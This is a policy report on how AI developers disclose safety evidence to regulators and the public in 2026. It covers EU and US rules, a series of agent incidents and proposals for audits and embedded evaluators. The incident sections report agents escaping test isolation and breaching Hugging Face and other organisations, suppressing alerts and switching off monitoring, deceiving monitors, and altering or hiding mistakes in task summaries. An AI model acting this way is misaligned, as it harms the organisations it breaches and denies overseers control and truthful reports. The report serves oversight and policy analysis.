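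### A full report for Brussels

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

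A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and files an interim report. The report describes the developer's tests and their results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples are likely to include some failures if failures are common, whereas a developer choosing its own examples could easily pick only flattering ones.

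The code also asks for more about incidents than the American state laws do. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to health, property or the environment

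The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company in Cruise's position would therefore have to keep correcting its account. A single death is enough to require a report, and a theft of model weights can require one even if nobody has used the stolen weights.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete or misleading information. On paper, these powers are the strongest protection in the table against the regulator being left uninformed.

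The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one they have already assessed. The developer makes the first judgement on each of these points, so it could give the AI Office all ten test results and publish very little.

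Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a break-in to the Commission's computers. But Turner and his colleagues could compare the FDA's reviews with journal articles only because the agency still had records of trials from many years earlier. If the AI Office deletes a Model Report, nobody will be able to compare the original with what was published.

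Article 78 restricts disclosure but allows the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The EU's general law on access to documents also allows the release of commercial information when there is an overriding public interest, an argument that Seife could not use under the American FOIA. It is unclear how much either law would help a researcher who requests a Model Report. For now, the EU's rules do much more to keep officials informed than to prevent the public from being shown only a favourable selection of the evidence.

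### The American testing centre stops publishing

The US federal government has no comparable law. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It used to publish some of its results. In November 2024, for example, the centre, then under an earlier name, and its British counterpart published the results of their joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers could compare the government testers' account with the company's own.

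In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times that relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. The White House had also told it to take down an announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

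In August, Semafor reported that the White House had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models but did not plan to publish the details. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The public therefore could not find out what would count as a failure, although the two companies knew something about how the government would judge a model.

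By November the centre was still not publishing reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

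The centre was weak even before this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally obliged to listen to the centre. It also reports that the centre was only marginally involved when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although its staff seem to have tested Mythos a few days earlier. So even if the centre has all the evidence, decision-makers may not use it, as happened with the early findings on SVB.

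### Security reasons and the replies to them

Officials have not fully defended the silence in public, but the reports suggest several reasons for it. Some new models can carry out cyberattacks, and publishing the details of how they do so would help criminals. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which any government would want to keep private. He also doubts there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

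As with the filter in the earlier example, most of the danger comes from the methods. The centre could publish how often a model succeeded and what success rate would lead the government to delay a release, while withholding the steps. If publishing even the model's success rate would be dangerous before a repair, the centre could publish it afterwards.

A government that wants a head start in cyberattacks has a conflict of interest when it tests AI models for safety. If its testers learn that a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software, its security agencies may prefer to keep the flaw secret so they can use it, even though everyone else would be safer if the software's owner fixed it. Secrecy may sometimes be right, but a department that benefits from it is poorly placed to judge when it is.

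There is also a case for hiding tests from developers, who could train a model to do well on questions they had seen, much as Volkswagen built its cars to pass the official test. But the White House discussed its framework with two leading developers and hid the details from the public. Unless those talks left out the tests themselves, this secrecy would not stop a company from preparing for them.

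Critics point to products that the government tests in the open. Semafor's columnist concedes that there are no secret methods for approving medicines or secret safety tests for cars. The Associated Press describes how NHTSA crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. But nobody can use a crash-test result to attack a car's owner, so the comparison is a better argument for publishing a test's criteria than for publishing its raw results.

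Critics of the White House's closer involvement fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen at once. The main problem is that outsiders cannot tell which is happening, because they have no published findings to compare with the government's decisions. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company benefits most from an agency's silence under these conditions.

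American federal practice therefore does little to ensure that regulators are informed, because companies can decline to take part. Since June 2026 it has done almost nothing to keep the public record from being selective, because the government no longer publishes the results that could correct the system cards companies still release.

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access and has no direct regulatory powers, but it has continued to publish. In May 2024 it released test results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, and reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all of them. Because of the colour names, readers could not tell which company's model was worst. California's annual totals will have the same limitation.

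Some of UK AISI's findings now appear under the model's real name in the developer's documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI, but none from the American centre. The American testers may have found vulnerabilities too, but their results may have stayed inside the government. The UK AISI entries show that a government tester can let the public know about failures without publishing complete instructions for causing them.

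Money may explain part of the difference. Transformer put the American centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan, and said UK AISI had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press excluded the loan and put the American centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. But a shortage of money cannot explain why the American centre stopped publishing its assessments while it was still testing models.

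UK AISI's practice reduces the risk of a selective public record, because a developer's customers can read about some failures that the developer did not find. It does less to keep regulators informed, since a company can refuse access or withhold a model. The published findings are also selective. The company controls its system card, and UK AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose cooperation it needs for its next test. Readers of a system card cannot tell how many vulnerabilities UK AISI found beyond those listed.

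## What AI companies told officials and the public in 2026

Six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often over the internet, without a person directing each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since acknowledged other intrusions by their systems. This section traces when companies, officials and the public learned of these cases.

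### A breach that the victim announced

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the kind of test OpenAI was running.

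Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it announced this the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI made this finding a week after the attack ended. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

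In this case Hugging Face, the victim, had the safety evidence before OpenAI, the developer, did. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, officials and the public might have stayed uninformed even though nobody at OpenAI was hiding anything.

It is unclear when officials first heard about the Hugging Face hack. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta had already dealt with OpenAI in 2025, when he approved its restructuring in return for binding commitments on security.

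Officials in other states used the published accounts to decide what to ask. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines the events it covers by referring to a blog post by OpenAI and a technical report by Hugging Face. It specifies the versions online on a particular day in August, so later edits to those pages would not change what it covers. A coalition of 15 states also demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

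### What METR and Redwood added

On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, calling the breach a "warning shot". It said several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own reports the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

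METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A reader who knew only that "several models" were involved could have imagined something much smaller.

METR also disagreed with Hugging Face, the victim, about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. An engineer who accepted the first explanation might move the answers somewhere safer and consider the problem solved, but if METR is right, the agents would still have had a reason to break in. Both groups published their arguments, so other researchers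 can compare them.

Hugging Face could observe only its own computers, so counts of messages between OpenAI's agents must come from OpenAI's records. A reviewer can't produce those counts without the company's cooperation. OpenAI says it commissioned an independent report on the incident, but companies usually have some say over the subject of the reviews they commission. Still, OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

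### Too small for SB 53

California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). That decision is consistent with the law's wording, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and there is no sign that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.

The breach could otherwise have qualified only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls. In a lawsuit, the state now accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which sounds close to this category. But SB 53 also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and people can disagree about whether an attack on a library of AI models meets that requirement.

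SB 53's promise to keep reports secret achieves little if the law does not require a report when hundreds of agents attack another company. California will also leave such cases out of the anonymised totals it starts publishing in 2027. If every case from 2026 fell below the reporting threshold, the state could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for a year in which agents from two companies broke into at least four other organisations.

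A reporting trigger that depends on injury also delays the first warning. If one loss of control in a hundred injures someone, then on average 99 harmless ones will occur before a company has to report one, and engineers could have learned from any of them. But a broader trigger would bring in many trivial reports, and the FDA agreed to accept summaries of stapler failures because it was receiving so many near-identical reports.

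State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier, broader bill. OpenAI opposed California's AI safety legislation that year but now wants SB 53 to go further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit this description. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and the state would learn nothing from that unless developers also reported what they found.

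### Incidents that surfaced later

On 4 September a group of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had taken over the wiki in the spring. People at OpenAI knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

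OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The researchers who ran the low-dose venlafaxine trial gave a similar reason for never publishing it as a separate article, saying that the result added too little. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, because a repeated problem shows outsiders that the developer has not yet fixed it. No rule clearly required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The company has signed the EU's code of practice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki episode does not clearly fit either category.

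OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had reported it. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. According to news reports on 23 September, an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government health database without authorisation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against the leading AI companies, lists this case among others, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

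Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

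| Event | When the company knew | When officials knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it | Days from company to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 20 July | "Since the start", according to California's attorney general | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Weeks before publication | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers | Unclear, but several weeks |
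| OpenAI: Australian health database | Unclear | Unclear | 23 September | News reports | Unclear |
| OpenAI: escape during a training run | 20 September | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI | 5 at most |
| OpenAI: research model altered its task summaries | 9 August | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | 38 |
| OpenAI: model in training hid mistakes in its summaries | 9 July | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | 69 |
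| OpenAI: unauthorised use of an access key, and an unrequested file upload | 25 May | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | 114 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | Unclear, but at least 91 days after the first breach |

OpenAI published quickly when a victim had already gone public, and again in late September, when reporters and state officials were watching it closely. It took five to sixteen weeks to publish the cases that nobody else had noticed. Outside attention may explain the difference, but the cases also varied in seriousness, and there are too few on this list to separate the two causes.

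The column for officials is nearly empty because companies and agencies seldom announce when one has informed the other. An outsider who learns in September about a May event therefore cannot tell whether the regulator knew all along or also didn't know. The first case calls for more publication and the second for stronger reporting duties, so it is harder to decide which law to write without the dates.

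### OpenAI's rules for its own disclosures

OpenAI responded to criticism over the wiki with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure:

1. Any employee can flag a possible incident.
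2. Staff from the safety and alignment teams establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.
3. They decide whether to publish, and how much more work the case needs first.
4. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

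OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a complex case, so the framework sets no deadline for the kind of incident that matters most to outsiders. Some delay is reasonable, since a victim may need time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. But OpenAI announced its part in the breach one day after identifying it and published the details five weeks later, so a firm deadline for a short first notice would have been practical even in that case.

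The framework would have sped up the smaller disclosures. OpenAI previously made them in an "ad hoc" way, as it admits in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and often waited until it had several to report together or a new system card to put them in. It released six reports with the framework. The discovery dates in the table come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI found one case on 9 August. If the 12-day limit had applied from the day of discovery, it would have published that case by 25 August, about three weeks sooner than it did.

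Publication deadlines do not help with incidents the developer has not noticed. According to The Indian Express, a model uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be the upload that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. If so, the company took about seven months to notice the upload and almost four more to disclose it publicly.

OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often models misbehave or how severe the incidents can be. Its staff also decide which cases to publish, so readers cannot tell whether employees flagged seven cases or 70. Dye described the same difficulty with silent managers. A running count of flagged cases, even without details, would solve much of this because readers could see how many the company had held back.

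The framework covers disclosure to the public. OpenAI was still working on a way to report such incidents to the US government, so for at least a few weeks it had clearer written rules for telling the public about a misbehaving model than for telling the government. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

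### More than 80 incidents, of which 27 were public

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in early September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, as part of a wider inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

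The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. NPR reports that the larger figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had found on their own.

The 80 incidents are losses of control, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta was less careful. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described them all as cyber incidents. As a prosecutor, he has a reason to choose the more alarming description. An agent that reached the internet during a test and did nothing harmful there could count as a loss of control, but few people would call it a cyberattack.

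No court has tested any of these claims. According to NPR, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He added that the company had published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. In the statements news outlets quoted, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why the public total was lower.

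There may be innocent explanations. OpenAI could still be investigating some of the cases or waiting for a third party to repair a weakness. The two totals may also use different units. One of OpenAI's September reports treated 27 altered task summaries as a single incident (the number appears unrelated to the 27 in the lawsuit). A company could therefore easily reach very different totals from the same events.

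If the allegation is correct, officials knew of at least 54 incidents that the public did not know about. Similarly, the FDA's files on antidepressants contained failed trials that never appeared in journals. Customers choosing an AI supplier in early November would have lacked evidence that officials had, as did doctors who read only the published trials.

The FDA case is only partly similar, because the FDA had the results of each trial, while California seems to have had little more than a total count of incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports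 that Bonta's office told reporters OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". By the state's account, the public record covered only some of the incidents, and the regulator did not know what had happened in most of them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to the subpoena or in earlier conversations with Bonta's office. If the company volunteered it in July, officials knew far more than the public for four months. If the company disclosed it only when legally compelled in October, until then officials were as unaware of the incidents as the public, much like Cruise's regulators before they obtained the full video of its crash. In either case, the figure seems to have come from an investigation by a prosecutor, who could demand answers, and none of this information had to go through SB 53's reporting channel.

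The lawsuit then made the information public. If OpenAI had filed the same information as incident reports under SB 53, the law would have exempted it from public-records requests. Bonta included it in a complaint because he had to persuade a judge. He also based the case on older California laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, under which it matters whether OpenAI misled the public. Reporting confidentially to an official is no defence to a claim that a company's public statements were false.

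The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation against each of the two defendants and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The order probably matters more than the penalties. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting one violation for each customer who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger figure.

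### Counts that depend on who is looking

The figure of 80 may be too low. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer that counts incidents with its monitoring system will miss those in which the system failed. The nonprofits' lawsuit claims that several companies were reportedly investigating "thousands" of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. That claim is also untested, and it covers more companies and probably uses a looser definition.

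OpenAI's total also does not prove that it is more careless than its rivals. A developer that lost control of its agents 400 times but noticed only 40 cases would list fewer incidents than one that lost control 100 times and noticed 80. Under pressure from reporters, researchers and state officials, OpenAI has carried out a broad review of its models' activity, and other developers may not have searched as hard. A reader who chose a supplier by the published totals could therefore pick the company with the weakest monitoring.

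Most of the known cases also left traces on other organizations' computers. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion, and the researchers rebuilt the deleted wiki pages from the site's edit history. According to Mint, Bonta's office alleges that swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's internal systems. Outsiders could not have found such an incident without the company's records.

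## Independent scrutiny without full publication

An outsider can examine a company's internal records without publishing them. Financial auditors, for example, read a company's accounts in private and issue an opinion that investors can use. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to try one. How well these arrangements protect people depends on who chooses the examiner, who pays, what the examiner may see, who may publish the conclusions, and whether the public can find out which tests took place.

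### Auditors with access to confidential records

Readers of even a very long system card might not know under what conditions the company ran a test or whether it left out a bad result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Some details ought to stay secret, and others mean little to non-experts. They expect confidential information to become more important, partly because developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use and models may deliberately perform badly on tests.

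Under one proposal, independent auditors would check developers' claims against confidential records and publish their conclusions. The auditors would examine the whole company, since a model that passes its tests can still do harm if thieves copy it or managers ignore warnings. They would interview staff and study training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models. The company could let only a few of the auditors read the most sensitive documents, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

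Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, mostly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the whole company | The near-term goal for the leading companies |
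| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Check still more for themselves, until at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The audits feasible today protect better against mistakes and exaggeration than against lies. For example, an auditor who accepted Volkswagen's laboratory data would have found nothing wrong with them.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, because an auditor who depends on the company's money has the same problem as the old auditors in Gujarat. They propose a new body to supervise auditors, as an American board already does for the auditors of listed companies. Some of the writers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from an audit requirement.

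The company's board and executives would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Regulators would see the full report only in some cases. Such an audit could therefore improve the public record but leave the regulator uninformed, unless a law gives officials the unredacted report. The Illinois audit law does not give them that access.

### How much an evaluator can see

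Evaluators often have much less access than this. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

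| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey box: the evaluator also sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White box: the evaluator can inspect all of the model's workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

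Evaluators also need enough time. If a filter fails on average once in every 100 attempts, an evaluator with time for 50 attempts has a 39 percent chance of seeing a failure. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99 percent. An evaluator who knows how the company tested the filter can also concentrate on whatever the company overlooked.

Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around a safeguard, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly deal with these problems using methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements.

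Even complete access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. A company may also use a model internally for months before release. Test results can have limits too, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative much beyond the settings tested.

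### Safety claims that nobody can rerun

Scientists guard against bad measurements by repeating each other's work. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness when a result matters more. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that in AI safety, results that matter more are often shared less openly. They call this an "evidential inversion".

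Outsiders can check some kinds of claim more easily than others. When researchers report how well a program recognises images, others can usually get the code, the model and the test set. When a developer reports that its model refuses harmful requests, others often get only a summary score. A report that outside testers found the model gave no significant help with weapons may be a few paragraphs long and omit the test protocol. When a developer concludes that its model poses little risk to society, readers can trace almost none of the method.

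This ranking is partly the writers' judgement, but they also cite a 2025 transparency index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100. Six major developers scored zero for disclosing information about their models. None adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap may make a model's score misleadingly high.

Published scores can be impossible to compare when developers don't publish their test protocols. For example, two filters might each let through 5 percent of attack attempts. One developer tries each attack once and reports a failure rate of 5 percent. The other tries each attack ten times, counts a failure if any attempt gets through, and reports about 40 percent if the attempts are independent. A customer who saw only the scores would choose the first filter, although the two are equally good.

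Anthropic was unusually cooperative about Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and UK AISI and a British research centre evaluated the model separately. But important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and Vishwarupe and colleagues found that outsiders could not reproduce the tests behind the safety claims.

They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper and the evidence needed to check it. The rules would depend on how dangerous that evidence is:

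- If publication is safe, the authors release enough for anyone to rerun the test.
- If publication is dangerous but confidential review is possible, a panel or approved auditors inspect the evidence. The public gets a summary and the reasons for each redaction.
- If even confidential review is impossible, the authors may mention the claim but may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

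The last rule allows a developer to withhold its evidence but discourages this, because the developer then cannot ask readers to rely on its conclusion. A regulator could adopt the same rule and give no credit for tests that its staff cannot inspect. The conference has limited power, because a developer can avoid its rules by putting the claim in a system card.

### Different details for different readers

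In 2024, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed an early scheme for developers to report safety information to government, industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has since proposed three tiers for reporting tests of biological risk, with the amount of detail depending on the reader. Tiers allow a developer to publish its conclusions while withholding details that could help someone cause harm. But if the developer decides which details belong in each tier and nobody independent checks, it can withhold an embarrassing result by classifying it as dangerous.

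The choice of which version of a model to report on can be just as misleading. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues that developers should report results both before and after they add safeguards, to officials and in part to the public. An invented comparison shows why:

| | Dangerous tasks completed before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
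| Model B | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

If someone stole both models and removed their safeguards, Model A would be far more dangerous. A reader who saw only the results after safeguards would miss this and think the models equally safe. With only the results before safeguards, a reader would wrongly assume that Model A's ordinary users could easily misuse it.

Company staff may also use a model with its safeguards reduced, as OpenAI was doing with the research model most involved in the Hugging Face attack. Test results for the public version would have provided little information about that model. Officials could receive full results for both versions, while the public received broad categories, such as "high capability before safeguards, low after". But nobody outside the company checks the results under either this arrangement or tiers, so a false figure would mislead both officials and the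 public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported.

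They then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two unnamed people say that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

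Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, also included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

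Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, from РБК-Україна, mentions in passing that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, but this is weak evidence on its own.

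On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
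- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This access falls short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale, whose researchers exposed the wiki episode, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

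OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's terms are at least easier to judge than a general promise of independence.

| | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | What outsiders learn about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
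| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Unsettled, with standard terms to prevent shopping around | Unsettled | Confidential records, models and staff | Auditor and company, in summary or with redactions | The audit's scope |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, but details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
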